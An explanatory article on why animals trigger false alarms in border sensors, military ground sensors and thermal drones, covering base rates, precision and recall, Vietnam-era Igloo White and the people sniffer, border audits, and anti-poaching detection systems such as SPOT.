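# Animals Misidentified as Threats by Autonomous Drones and Sensors: Causes, Detection and Prevention

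## How an animal becomes a false alarm

Many border towers, perimeter alarms and armed drones depend on a target classifier, which is software that labels whatever a sensor picks up as, for example, a person, vehicle or animal. Labeling a harmless thing as a target is a false positive, and a false positive that triggers an alert is a false alarm. Animals are a common cause because they are warm, move at speeds close to a person's, and cross the same ground as the people guards want to find. The problem dates back to the ground sensors of the 1960s and now also affects drones that select their own targets.

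Suppose a dog runs barking past a guarded position at night, within range of a microphone, a ground sensor, a thermal camera and a radar. Each instrument measures a different physical quantity, and software then uses those measurements to assign a label such as "dog" or "person".

### What each sensor gets from the dog

A microphone can pick up a barking dog that a camera would miss, because microphones need neither light nor a clear line of sight, as *Descriptor* (2026), a paper presenting a dataset of gunshot recordings, points out. The fundamental frequency of a dog's voice, which listeners hear as its pitch, ranges from 90 to 1,010 hertz across the studies compared in *Acoustic Analysis of Vocalizations in Malinois Dogs*, and that range overlaps with human voices. How the system responds to a bark depends on the classes its software can assign to sounds. *Noise2Weight* (2020) describes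 a drone detector trained with dog barks, car horns and drilling as examples of non-drone sound, so it should dismiss a bark.

A geophone, a common ground sensor, picks up the vibration of paws hitting the soil. *Poaching Detection Technologies*, a survey of tools for protecting wildlife, reports that the quality of this signal depends heavily on the type of soil. The same dog may therefore register clearly on one stretch of a perimeter and faintly on the next. The useful clue in the signal is the rhythm of the steps. In *Collaborative Multi-sensor Classification via Sparsity-based Representation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) compared how four kinds of sensor recorded one person walking, and the seismic trace showed this rhythm most clearly.

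Passive infrared sensors and thermal cameras both detect heat. A passive infrared sensor reacts to warmth moving across its view but makes no picture. *Animation and Chirplet-Based Development of a PIR Sensor Array for Intruder Classification* (2016) describes work towards a tower of such sensors that could tell people from animals about the size of a dog or a tiger, and both from plants moving in the wind. A thermal camera makes a picture from the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so it works at night, but the shape it shows is an unreliable way to identify an animal. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) notes that an animal's appearance changes with the viewing direction far more than a pedestrian's does, and that vegetation often hides part of the animal. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali,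 2026) reports that a person seen from a drone at 100 metres or more covers only a few pixels. At that size, a dog and a crouching person have hardly any shape left to compare.

A radar detects motion by sending out radio waves and measuring how the frequency of the echo shifts. Movement towards or away from the radar shifts it by 2f₀v/c, where f₀ is the transmitted frequency, v the speed along the line of sight and c the speed of light. Legs and trunk move at different speeds, so a walking body produces a pattern of shifts called its micro-Doppler signature. *Time-Frequency Spectral Signature of Limb Movements and Height Estimation* (Balal, Balal and colleagues, 2020) compared a walking adult with a walking dog using a 94-gigahertz radar. The dog's body moved at about 1.6 metres per second and the adult's at about 0.6, producing shifts of roughly 1,000 and 380 hertz. The dog also took more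 steps and returned a weaker echo, and its front and hind legs reached the same top speed, whereas a person's arms swing more slowly than the legs. But the test used only one dog, at no more than 25 metres, and 0.6 metres per second is a very slow walk for an adult. A person in a hurry would move about as fast as the dog, so the movement and rhythm of the limbs are better evidence than speed.

Software can learn these patterns, though it performs somewhat worse on new data. Buchman, Drozdov and colleagues trained a neural network to tell pedestrians from animals by radar (*Pedestrian and Animal Recognition Using Doppler Radar Signature and Deep Learning*, 2022). The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen pedestrian as more pedestrian-like than a randomly chosen animal was 0.95 on a public test set and somewhat over 0.85 on a private one.

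A guard who hears barking knows that a dog is coming, but a camera classifier works only on pixels and cannot use the sound. The bark is the clearest evidence of the dog, and the system can use it only if the designers add sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors before a decision.

### From signal to alert

In January 2024, US Customs and Border Protection presented a slide showing how ground sensors and surveillance towers work together. According to The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol AI Is Always Watching* (2024), a triggered ground sensor alerts a tower, and the tower's software identifies, classifies and tracks the object before handing it over to people. An earlier agency statement, which Corridor News carried in *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*, describes the steps inside the tower. Radar detects movement, a camera turns towards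 it, algorithms search the picture for people or vehicles, and an agent receives an alert.

In such a chain, a detector finds where in the image or signal an object may be, and a classifier labels it, often in the same pass. A tracker links the detections from one moment to the next, so that a hundred pictures of one dog count as one dog. Each label comes with a confidence score. VRROOM's *Inside Palmer Luckey’s Bid To Build A Border Wall* describes a demonstration of the defence company Anduril's early border system, in which the display showed "PERSON 98%" for a man in the sagebrush and "ANIMAL 86%" for a calf. The second figure can be read as "right 86 times in 100" only if someone has checked that the scores match how often the labels are correct. Engineers call this match calibration, and trained networks tend to be overconfident. The last element is the threshold, the score above which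 the system raises an alert or acts.

*TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for a complete surveillance system that pairs a visible-light camera with a thermal one. The tracker discards any detection that scores below 0.1. A detection of 0.6 or more can start a new track, which is confirmed after three matches, or a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. Detections between 0.1 and 0.6 cannot start a track, but they can keep a confirmed one going. A dog that briefly scores high as a "person", perhaps while it faces the camera, can therefore stay on the screen afterwards with much lower scores.

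The list of possible labels matters as much as the scores. TriNetra's detector reports six classes: person, car, bus, motorcycle, truck and lamp. It builds on a network with 80 everyday classes, including dog, but reads out only the channels needed for those six. It can therefore only ignore a dog or give it one of the six labels. Most dogs will probably score low on all six and go unreported, which is what a guard wants. But if a dog scores high on "person", there is no "dog" label to compete with it.

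### Three judgements in one alert

An alert from a chain like this can combine three judgements: that something is there, that it is a person, and that it is hostile. An animal can cause an error in each.

A ground sensor that reacts to a dog has correctly detected that something is there. The false alarm arises when guards, or the system's rules, treat that presence as an intrusion. Nick Miroff, who reported on the border towers for the Washington Post in July 2020, lists cattle, deer and peccaries (pig-like animals) among the animals that set off sensors and brought out agents.

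The classifier labels the detected object. It can mislabel a dog as a person because the dog covers too few pixels or stands at an odd angle, or because the classifier has no class for dogs.

None of these sensors measures hostility. A person near a border or a base may be a farmer, a hiker, or a soldier of either side. Matthew Steckman, then Anduril's chief revenue officer, told Miroff that the system can distinguish a person, a cow, a vehicle, an aircraft and a ship at a distance, and added, "We don't know anything below that level". According to the border agency's statement, agents determine what the item is and whether it poses a threat.

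TriNetra's "threat reasoning" stage exists only as a design, but the system does have rules that flag suspicious behaviour. One rule flags pacing, defined as at least two sharp reversals of direction within the last 20 movement measurements, and applies only to tracks labelled "person" or "motorcycle". A dog running up and down a fence doesn't trigger the rule if the detector ignores it, but can if the detector labels it a person. The wrong label then produces what looks like a second, independent sign of danger. This example is inferred from the published rules, not taken from a recorded incident.

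In some systems, a detection leads to an attack. The OECD incident report *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) records that a Russian drone selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia by itself in July 2026. Developers typically train such drones on broad categories like "person" or "military truck", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. These categories don't include "hostile", so the operators in effect make that judgement in advance when they choose where to send the drone, and anything there that matches a category becomes a target. Investigators have not reported that the Zaporizhzhia strike involved an animal, but if a drone labelled a dog in such an area as a "person", nobody would be watching a screen to correct it.

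### What 97% accuracy would mean

Anduril claimed in 2020 that its software could distinguish an animal from a human with 97% accuracy. Miroff's article, which reports the claim, does not define "accuracy". To see what the figure might mean for an agent, suppose that the software labels 97% of animals and 97% of people correctly, that every "person" label triggers an alert, and that 1,000 animals and 10 people pass the tower.

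| What passed | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.7 (true positives) | 0.3 (missed people) | 10 |
| Animals | 30 (false positives) | 970 (correctly ignored) | 1,000 |
| Total | 39.7 | 970.3 | 1,010 |

Recall is the share of real targets that produce an alert, here 9.7 out of 10, or 97%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, here 9.7 out of 39.7, or about 24%. About three in four alerts would send an agent after an animal, even though the software misclassifies only 3% of animals.

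The cause is the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything that passes the sensor. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of animals that set off an alert, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The same software would have a precision of 76% with 100 people among the 1,000 animals, but only 3% with one person. To reach 90% with ten people, it could mislabel only about one of the 1,000 animals, rather than the thirty implied by the assumed error rate.

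The calculation assumes that 97% holds for both classes. Accuracy more often means the share of all labels that are correct, and on this traffic an agent could learn little from that figure about how many people the software missed or how many false alerts it raised. Software that found all ten people and raised 30 false alerts would be right 980 times out of 1,010, or 97%. Software that missed all ten people and raised 20 false alerts would also score 97%, and software that never raised an alert would score 99%.

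Precision and recall are more informative, though they too depend on the threshold and the data. A higher threshold usually removes false alarms but misses some real people, so designers have to weigh a missed intruder against a wasted patrol. *The Case for AI-Enabled Gate Monitoring as Farm Security in the UK* (2026), a review of research on rural security, cites a test of a camera-trap model called TrapTracker at a threshold of 0.90. TrapTracker's "human" labels were correct 99% of the time (precision), and it detected 95% of the humans (recall). For animals, precision was 82% and recall was 92%. The pictures came from a study of outdoor recreation, where people are presumably plentiful, which raises the precision for humans. At a remote fence with one person to every hundred animals, the same model's precision for humans would be lower. Most of the abstracts in the review contain little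 about false alarms.

Detectors can perform much worse in the field than on benchmarks. Venkat and Anjali report that two other researchers ran a person detector on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. The detector had reached 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on a standard set of mountain-search images, but in the real search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. In Venkat and Anjali's own tests, a detector whose threshold they had set at one location produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended number of false alarms at new locations.

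The border example counts each animal once, but the classifier processes hundreds of frames of a cow that grazes in view for a minute. If every frame carried an independent 3% chance of a "person" label, thirty frames would give a 60% chance of at least one. The real figure is lower because successive frames resemble each other, and a tracker that requires several matches lowers it further. Even so, the error rate per frame is a poor guide to the number of alerts per night. *TaFall* (2026), a paper on thermal sensors that detect falls in the home, notes that a 2% false-alarm rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day when the device runs continuously.

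For military sensors, real threats are far rarer than ten in a thousand. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, by Kelsey Atherton for Brookings, cites these figures from a Pentagon advisory board. If the batteries had seen every flight and mislabelled 3% of them as missiles, they would have produced about 1,230 false warnings. The actual errors included shooting down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, which killed three people. In the F/A-18 case, the system recommended firing, and the operator who had to approve the launch agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

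## Ground sensors and animals, 1967 to 2014

Militaries have used unattended sensors to direct attacks since at least the Vietnam War, when animals were already causing false alarms. In late 1967 the United States began operating microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads in Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. The operation became known as Igloo White. Correll's history of the operation, *Igloo White* (2004), puts the number of sensors at about 20,000.

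### From a vibration to an air strike

Most of the sensors were either acoustic or seismic. The acoustic ones were microphones with radios that picked up engines and voices. They hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes or stuck in the ground like darts. The most common type was a 25-pound seismic device that lodged in the soil and responded to vibrations from trucks and people. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the fall. The batteries ran down within weeks, and aircraft had to drop replacements.

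A seismic sensor turns ground movement into a voltage. *Towards Long Range Detection of Elephants Using Seismic Signals* (Wijayaraja, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a modern geophone that produces 85.8 volts for each metre per second of ground velocity. An elephant's footfall 3 to 12 metres away moves the ground at about 49 micrometres per second, producing roughly 4 millivolts. At 40 metres, the figures fall to 17 micrometres per second and 1.5 millivolts. Signal strength therefore depends on distance as well as weight, so a sensor that reports every vibration above a set strength cannot distinguish a small animal close by from a person further away.

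Signals from the sensors in Laos were too weak to reach a ground station, so an aircraft circled the trail at all hours and relayed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM computers there held maps of the trail and the position of each sensor, so analysts knew at once where something had set off a sensor. They worked out a convoy's direction and speed from the order in which the sensors in a string responded, and predicted where it would be. An airborne command post then directed the strike, and attacking aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

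Aircraft could attack trucks detected by ground sensors without anyone seeing the target. According to Correll, an Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely, so aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone where the trucks were supposed to be. Other aircraft looked for trucks themselves. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective weapon against trucks, carried night-vision cameras and found most of its own targets.

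### Frogs and other false alarms

Seismic sensors and analysts could detect people and trucks more easily than they could separate them from false alarms. Correll lists wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, "especially frogs", as the sources of these alarms. He gives no count or explanation for the frogs. A likely reason is that they were numerous and could land right beside a sensor, where even a light impact could trigger it. False alarms may also have made up a larger share of detections in the wet months from June to October, when traffic on the trail decreased or stopped and frogs were presumably most active.

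The designers did not always know which animals lived along the trail. They considered disguising sensors as dog droppings, but gave up the idea when they learned that there were no dogs there.

Analysts guarded against false alarms mainly by looking for activations along a string of sensors, because a frog can set off one sensor many times but won't set off four in a row at the speed of a truck. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of a 1971 Air Force report, records the view at the surveillance centre that three or four reliable seismic sensors were enough to confirm truck traffic. In a ten-day test in January 1970, three observation aircraft carried receivers that picked up the sensors' signals directly. The crews recorded 402 activations and found 31 sequences among them that indicated moving trucks. Airmen checked 15 of these sequences by eye and saw 31 trucks.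 The published results don't give the number of sequences that turned out to have no truck behind them, which is needed to calculate a false-alarm rate.

Later sensors also let operators check alarms by sound, using a microphone they could switch on by radio command. The Air Force found this useful for strings of sensors with high false-alarm rates, but there were far more microphones than people to listen to them. Operators detected trucks 6% of the time when they sampled microphones at random in suspected truck parks, and 50% of the time when they listened only after a nearby engine detector had responded.

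The engine detector responded to radio pulses from the ignition of petrol engines. No animal produces such pulses, so this was a simple way to exclude frogs, but it also excluded diesel trucks and anyone on foot. Evaluators attributed the detector's false alarms, about 8% of the results in one trial, to weather and lightning. People and animals both make footfalls, and no comparably simple signal separates them.

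North Vietnamese troops knew about the sensors and, according to Correll, drove animals up the trail to produce false reports. This trick can work even against a string of sensors, because an animal driven along a path crosses them in sequence at walking pace, much as a column of soldiers would, whereas a wandering animal sets them off in no particular order.

It is not known how often such errors led to bombing. From July 1971 the surveillance centre could request strikes on the basis of sound alone, without first sending an aircraft to look. It had called in two such strikes by the time of the Air Force report, which lists their results as unknown. The Air Force's wider claims do not answer the question either. It reported 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 dry season, but a Senate subcommittee's staff wrote that most US officials did not take that figure seriously. The published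 data also do not separate the trucks that sensors had found from the rest.

### The people sniffer

The US Army tried to find soldiers by their smell with a "people sniffer", which adapted a wartime method for finding submarines from their diesel exhaust, as Reid Kirby explained in Army Chemical Review in 2007. The machine drew air over hydrochloric acid, which reacted with any ammonia, a component of human sweat, to form tiny particles of ammonium chloride. Water vapour then condensed on the particles in a chamber, and the machine measured the resulting fog.

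A soldier carried the first version on his back, and it detected him. The second flew on a helicopter about 50 feet above the ground or the treetops. Crews took a background reading and then looked for rises above it.

Ammonia is a poor marker for people because other animals also give it off. Keever reported in *Article on the people sniffer*, a press dispatch of September 1968, that the machine measured ammonia from water buffaloes, and that the source might have left up to six hours earlier. An American officer told her that "the machine doesn't make any distinction between people and water buffalo", or between one person and 500. An operator had to interpret the dials, and commanders were supposed to send in troops only when other intelligence supported a strong reading.

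Some units seem to have required less evidence before firing. The veteran Richard Elgin recalls in *Sniffer Missions* that if the machine detected urine where no friendly troops were present, his side would fire artillery at the spot. He adds, "Too bad for the monkeys and water buffalo!" He does not cite a specific incident, but his account describes how an animal's urine could lead to an artillery attack.

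It isn't clear that the machine could detect ammonia from the air at all. The Army had already deployed it when, in 1967, it sent John Baldeschwieler, a Stanford chemist on its scientific advisory panel, to Vietnam to find out. In Caltech's *John D. Baldeschwieler*, an oral history recorded in 2001, he recalls that the manufacturer, General Electric, had detected people only at short range in clean, isolated chambers. Kirby's article reports that the machine responded at random in the field trial, which used controlled helicopter flights to test it for the first time on known releases of ammonia.

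If that result is right, it also weakens the stories about buffaloes. A machine that responds at random to ammonia would give high readings over buffaloes, soldiers and empty forest alike, so the officer and the veteran may have been describing how the design suggested it would behave. The machine did detect smoke, including smoke from cooking fires, which may account for many of its successes.

The trial had little effect on the Army's use of the machine. In a 1969 report, one infantry division ranked it second only to visual sighting for finding enemy troops, and the Army made it a standard item in 1970. Army Chemical Review notes that crews trusted it because troops found destroyed bunkers and enemy dead where it had given readings. These finds show that some readings were correct, but to estimate precision, someone would also have had to count the places where troops searched and found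 only a dead buffalo or nothing at all.

### Ground sensors on the US border

The Border Patrol began using seismic and magnetic sensors in the early 1970s, and by 2005 it had more than 11,000 of them along the borders with Mexico and Canada. Agents buried them beside trails. When a sensor detected movement, it sent a radio signal to a communications centre, where a computer opened a record called a ticket and a dispatcher radioed an agent to go and look.

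The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Allegations Regarding Sensors*, from an investigation of the San Diego sector in the 1990s, compares a sensor to a doorbell, which someone has to answer to learn who or what is there. The number of "hits" is a poor guide to how many people are present because a sensor resets itself after each one. One person jumping up and down nearby can produce many hits, while some members of a group can slip past during the reset.

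When livestock kept setting off a sensor, staff could "inhibit" it. The sensor kept counting hits, but the computer opened no tickets and dispatchers sent nobody. This stopped the false alarms from cattle, but also the real alerts from people on the same trail. Supervisors also inhibited sensors when they had too few agents. One witness recalled a supervisor explaining that agents found it demoralizing to hear hits they could not respond to.

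The best figures on what set off the sensors come from *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. The auditors collected every ticket from six border sectors during five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005. The three southwestern sectors had 29,710 sensor alerts, about one every 44 seconds in each sector. Fewer than one in a hundred alerts led to an apprehension, for a total of 252.

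Nobody determined the cause of 62% of the southwestern alerts, because the dispatcher could not pass on the alert in time, no agent was free, or the agent arrived too late. The auditors broke down the remaining 38% as follows.

| Cause | Share of alerts with a known cause |
|---|---|
| Local or outbound traffic, trains, animals and similar causes, which an agent had to investigate | 90% |
| Faulty sensors, repair work or weather | 2% |
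| People crossing illegally, apprehended | 2% |
| People crossing illegally who turned back, got away or were waiting near the line | 6% |

The precision of these alerts was about 8% if a target means a person crossing illegally. The first row amounts to roughly 10,000 investigations in five days. Precision across all 29,710 alerts could differ, because agents may have missed more alerts when the most people were crossing. The auditors thought only a small percentage of the unexplained alerts came from people crossing illegally. Recall is unknown, since nobody knew how many people had crossed without setting off a sensor.

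The audit does not give the animal share of the 90% separately. "Animal" was one of 18 result codes in the computer system, so agents recorded at least some animals, but the audit groups them with cars and trains. A breakdown might not have been reliable anyway, because the sectors used the codes differently. One southwestern sector marked 10,252 sensor tickets "Unidentified" and three "Not Available", while another marked 7,503 "Not Available" and none "Unidentified". The audit shows that false alarms greatly outnumbered real ones and that animals caused some of them, but not whether animals caused more of them than passing cars did.

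The northern border shows the effect of the base rate. The three sectors there had 2,077 sensor alerts and five apprehensions. Agents had more time and determined the cause of 93% of the alerts, but less than 2% of those involved people crossing illegally.

Cameras might have spared agents many of these trips, but in 2005 dispatchers had to steer them by hand, whereas later camera towers turn towards a triggered sensor automatically. At one site, a single dispatcher handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, with three keyboards to control them. Apprehensions followed 57% of the southwestern tickets that began with a camera, but a person opened such a ticket only after looking at the picture and judging it suspicious.

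### How agents recognized a cow

Agents could still learn something from sensors that reported only movement, by reading several together. The DHS Office of Inspector General describes how experienced staff used the order and number of alerts from a string of sensors, and the time between alerts, to estimate the direction, speed and possible number of intruders.

North (2022), in *‘Damn, It’s That Cow Again.’*, describes a visit to a border station some decades earlier. An agent watching the readouts told him that a person heading north would set off one alarm at the border, another perhaps 100 yards further on, and then a third, at intervals that matched walking pace. That evening the middle alarm went off repeatedly while the next one stayed silent, and the agent concluded that a cow was grazing there.

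A person and an animal may produce identical individual signals that differ only in order and timing. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers the 100 yards between sensors in about 65 seconds, so three alarms in order, each about a minute after the last, fit a walker. Ten alarms from the middle sensor in ten minutes, with none from its neighbours, fit an animal that stays in one place.

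The story is an anecdote published by a group that campaigns for lower immigration, and it includes no evidence that anyone went out to check. An agent using the method could also mistake cattle walking along a trail to water for people, or a person resting beside the middle sensor for a cow. It works best for an agent who knows the ground and has time to watch a pattern develop. Finding that time must have been hard in a sector with a new alert every 44 seconds.

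### The footstep experiment

A string of sensors uses the movement from one sensor to the next. The alternative is to identify what is walking from the signal at a single spot. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory collected data to test this, and Dao and colleagues used the data to train and compare classifiers.

The researchers placed two sets of nine sensors 100 metres apart on a path. Each set had four microphones, three seismic sensors, one passive infrared sensor and one ultrasonic sensor. Volunteers made 68 round trips along the path. On 34 trips, they walked or ran without animals, alone, in pairs or in a group. On the other 34, they led animals: one person with a horse or a dog, two with a horse and a mule, three with a horse, a mule and a donkey, or a group with several dogs. Some participants carried backpacks or a metal pipe to vary the loads as they might vary at a border.

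From each pass the researchers took ten overlapping three-second segments around the strongest signal. The classifier had to decide whether the segments came from people alone or from people with animals. Its method, sparse representation, compares a new recording with stored examples. For each sensor it solves

Y = DA + L,

where Y is the new recording, D the collection of training examples, A the weight given to each example, and L interference. The solution should use only a few examples, and the same ones for every sensor, since all nine recorded the same event. The "group-sparse" version also favours examples from a single class. The interference term captures disturbances that affect all the sensors in a similar way, such as a passing car or a helicopter. The classifier then chooses the class whose examples reproduce the recording with the smallest error.

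The recordings are in two sets, DEC09 and DEC10, which may stand for two years or for two dates in the same month. The researchers trained on one set and tested on the other, then swapped them. This is a harder test than mixing all the recordings, because weather, background noise and equipment faults differ between sessions; two of the microphones, for example, failed during the DEC09 recordings. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. With equal numbers of trips in both classes, guessing would be right half the time.

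| Method and test set | One sensor (average) | Several sensors (average) | All nine sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier, on DEC09 | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| Support vector machine on DEC10 | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| Group-sparse model with interference term, on DEC09 | 79% | 92% | 95% |
| Group-sparse model with interference term, on DEC10 | 77% | 92% | 96% |

Adding sensors helped both methods, but it helped the group-sparse model more. The two test sets had only 60 and 72 samples. With all nine sensors, the model made three errors on each set. On DEC09 it labelled three passes by people alone as including animals, and on DEC10 it missed the animals in three passes.

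Swapping the training and test sessions reversed the direction of the support vector machine's errors. On DEC09 the classifier labelled every pass by people alone correctly but recognized only 14 of the 30 passes with animals. On DEC10 it recognized 86% of the passes with animals but only 56% of those by people alone. An operator therefore could not have known in advance whether to expect too many "animal" labels or too few.

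Cadence, the step rhythm that stood out in the seismic trace, differs between people and animals. A person usually walks at about two steps a second. A walking horse puts down four feet in a different rhythm and with heavier impacts, and a dog's steps are lighter and quicker. When a person leads an animal, the two rhythms overlap. Cadence is useful because it doesn't depend on signal strength. Changes in distance and soil can make footfalls look heavier or lighter without changing their rhythm.

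The classifier may have made little use of the rhythm of footfalls, however, and probably relied more on the character of individual footfalls and other sounds, such as hooves or harness. It used cepstral features, which describe repeating structure in a signal and are common in speech recognition, but kept only the first 500 values per segment. At the experiment's 10,000 measurements a second, those values should cover repetitions up to a twentieth of a second apart, while human steps come about half a second apart.

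The main weakness for studying false alarms, which Dao and colleagues acknowledge, is that every recording included at least one person. Ideally they would have compared people with wild animals, but recordings of wild animals alone were hard to collect, and this was the best data collection the Army's researchers had managed. The 95% therefore measures how well the model distinguished people with animals from people alone, which could help agents recognize smugglers with pack horses. It doesn't estimate how often a lone cow would raise an alarm, because both of the model's labels included a person.

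Wildlife researchers have since recorded animals but not people, because they wanted to detect animals. Wijayaraja and colleagues tested their geophone system on tame and wild elephants in Sri Lanka and detected footfalls up to 155.6 metres away. They also reviewed earlier work, in which one team classified the footfalls of elephants and other large mammals with 82% accuracy using a geophone and a high-quality sound card. A second team used the same method with a cheaper card and reached 50%.

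## Thermal cameras on drones, 2015 to 2020

Anti-poaching drones are the best-documented early attempt to distinguish people from animals in aerial images. Much poaching happens at night, when it is too dark for ordinary cameras, so conservation groups fitted drones with thermal cameras to search for poachers among elephants, lions and giraffes that were just as warm. Their research partners published the methods, error rates and some of the footage, which armed forces rarely do.

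Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* that skin temperature changes through the day as a body warms or cools itself, so no fixed temperature distinguishes a poacher from an animal. A thermal camera can show only that something is warmer than the ground around it, so software has to rely on size, shape and movement to tell people and animals apart.

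### Pixels on target

When a camera looks straight down, each pixel covers a width of ground equal to the drone's height multiplied by the pixel's width and divided by the lens's focal length. At 120 metres, a camera with 17-micrometre pixels and a 13-millimetre lens covers 120 × 0.017 / 13, or about 0.16 metres of ground per pixel. At that scale, a dog one metre long appears about six pixels long and two wide, and a person's shoulders span about three pixels.

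The Johnson criteria, published by the US Army researcher John Johnson in 1958, are the traditional way to judge whether that is enough. Johnson tested how much detail observers needed to detect a target (notice that something is there), recognise it (tell its general class, such as person or animal) or identify it (tell the exact type). He measured detail as the number of line pairs, each one dark bar and one light bar, that fit across the target's narrowest dimension. For an even chance of success, observers needed about one pair to detect a target, four to recognise it and 6.4 to identify it. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair, so the criteria can be used to calculate the maximum height for each task with the example camera.

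| Task | Pixels across the target | Maximum height for a person's shoulders (0.5 m) | Maximum height for a dog's back (0.3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 | 191 m | 115 m |
| Recognise | 8 | 48 m | 29 m |
| Identify | 13 | 30 m | 18 m |

At 120 metres, an observer would probably notice the person and have about an even chance of noticing the dog, but could not reliably tell them apart. The criteria are a rough guide because they describe human observers rather than software and don't account for movement.

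Wildlife researchers use a less strict rule. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (Burke, Rashman and colleagues, 2018) recommends at least ten pixels for identifying a species and measuring its temperature. With a similar camera, a drone can fly at up to 81.5 metres and meet this rule for an animal one metre long. Most of the difference from the table comes from counting pixels along the animal's length rather than across its narrowest side, as Johnson did. Flying lower gives more pixels but covers less ground, and even at 81.5 metres the picture covers only about 68 by 55 metres. Tilting the camera shows more of an animal's side, but the animal is then further away, and its size in pixels depends on where it appears in the picture.

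### Cows, students and hot rocks

Astronomers have long had to find faint objects only slightly larger than a pixel. In *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images*, Longmore, Collins and colleagues (2017) tried astronomical methods on people and cows at a farm in north-west England. They flew in July 2015 and deliberately chose easy conditions, with flat pasture, little vegetation and one species of animal.

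Their software first used a routine written for finding stars to pick out spots well above the background variation in the image. It then discarded any spot too large or too small to be an object between 0.5 and 2 metres across, given the drone's height and the camera's angle. Finally, it cut out a small square around each remaining spot and passed it to a classifier, which summarised the directions of the edges in the square and compared them with what it had learned from examples of humans, cows and empty ground.

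Below about 80 metres, the software was right at least 70% of the time on average, varying by about ten percentage points with the background. At 120 metres, its success rate was 10% lower. The camera had a 7.5-millimetre lens, so if its pixels were the usual 17 micrometres, a person's shoulders seen from directly above at 120 metres would have been about two pixels wide. Most of the cows the software missed were standing close together. The results were better over a whole video, because the software picked out every cow in many of the frames.

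Longmore and colleagues tested where in the picture the software failed by pasting in cows and humans that it had already recognised elsewhere. The software found them about equally often across most of the image, but almost never beside a road, because the sun had made the road much hotter than the fields.

The classifier learned to distinguish humans from empty ground and cows from empty ground. The published 70% success rate does not count confusions between humans and cows separately, so it does not show how often the classifier mistook a cow for a person.

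Detection was much harder in real terrain. In March 2017, Burke and colleagues, from the same university, had students pose as poachers in a Tanzanian woodland and flew a drone over them at 70 and 100 metres. Their software kept the hottest 1% of pixels if they stood out from their surroundings, and counted any patch 20 to 50 centimetres wide as a possible human. It had no classifier, so a warm animal of that size would have counted too.

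On a flight soon after seven in the morning, the software found all 11 students and made 15 detections in total at 70 metres. On an evening flight at the same site, it found 7 of 25 students and made 289 detections in total. These totals include objects counted more than once, so they overstate the number of separate false alarms. Rocks and branches still warm from the day caused many of the false alarms. Flying at 100 metres instead made no meaningful difference to the number of students found, which suggests that the background mattered more than the number of pixels in this test.

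### SPOT

Air Shepherd, a conservation programme, flew drones at night over national parks in Malawi and Zimbabwe. Crews watched the live thermal video for hours, and when they saw a person, they followed the person with the drone and guided rangers there. Their detection software, EyeSpy, outlined moving objects by their edges. It had 14 settings to adjust and could not tell wildlife from poachers.

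Bondi, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *SPOT Poachers in Action*, describe a system meant to do much of this watching. They first tried simpler methods, but marking everything above a certain brightness also marked vegetation, and comparing successive frames to find movement gave false detections around tall trees. Even people find such footage hard to interpret. *Video Labeling for Automatic Video Surveillance in Security Domains* (2017) includes a frame in which three humans look very much like the plants around them.

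SPOT, short for Systematic Poacher Detector, used Faster R-CNN, a neural network that proposes regions of an image likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. Bondi and colleagues started with a network already trained on everyday photographs, because neighbouring video frames are too similar to train one from scratch. Students labelled 70 videos by hand. The researchers then trained one model on 4,183 frames to find poachers and another on 18,480 frames to find animals. Crews could choose the model that suited the mission.

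The laboratory test used six other videos totaling 15,403 frames. Three showed animals and three showed poachers, grouped by how large the targets appeared. The table compares SPOT with EyeSpy as a novice would use it, and includes results from a later field test.

| Video | SPOT precision | SPOT recall | EyeSpy precision | EyeSpy recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large poachers | 40% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
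| Medium poachers | 10% | 0.7% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| Small poachers | 0% | 0% | 0.003% | 0.07% |
| Large animals | 56% | 23% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Medium animals | 15% | 0.7% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Small animals | 57% | 0.25% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Field test, poachers | 42% | 37% | 0.2% | 4.3% |

*Near Real-Time Detection of Poachers from Drones in AirSim* (Bondi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018) gives higher SPOT figures for medium animals, 55% precision and 1.3% recall, but does not explain the change.

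A recall of 1.9% could still be of some use, because a poacher stays in view for many frames. The laptop that Air Shepherd used in the field processed about 2.6 frames a second, so someone visible for 20 seconds would appear in about 52 of them, and SPOT would mark that person about once. But its precision was 40%, meaning most of its detections were wrong, so the crew would still have to check every box it drew.

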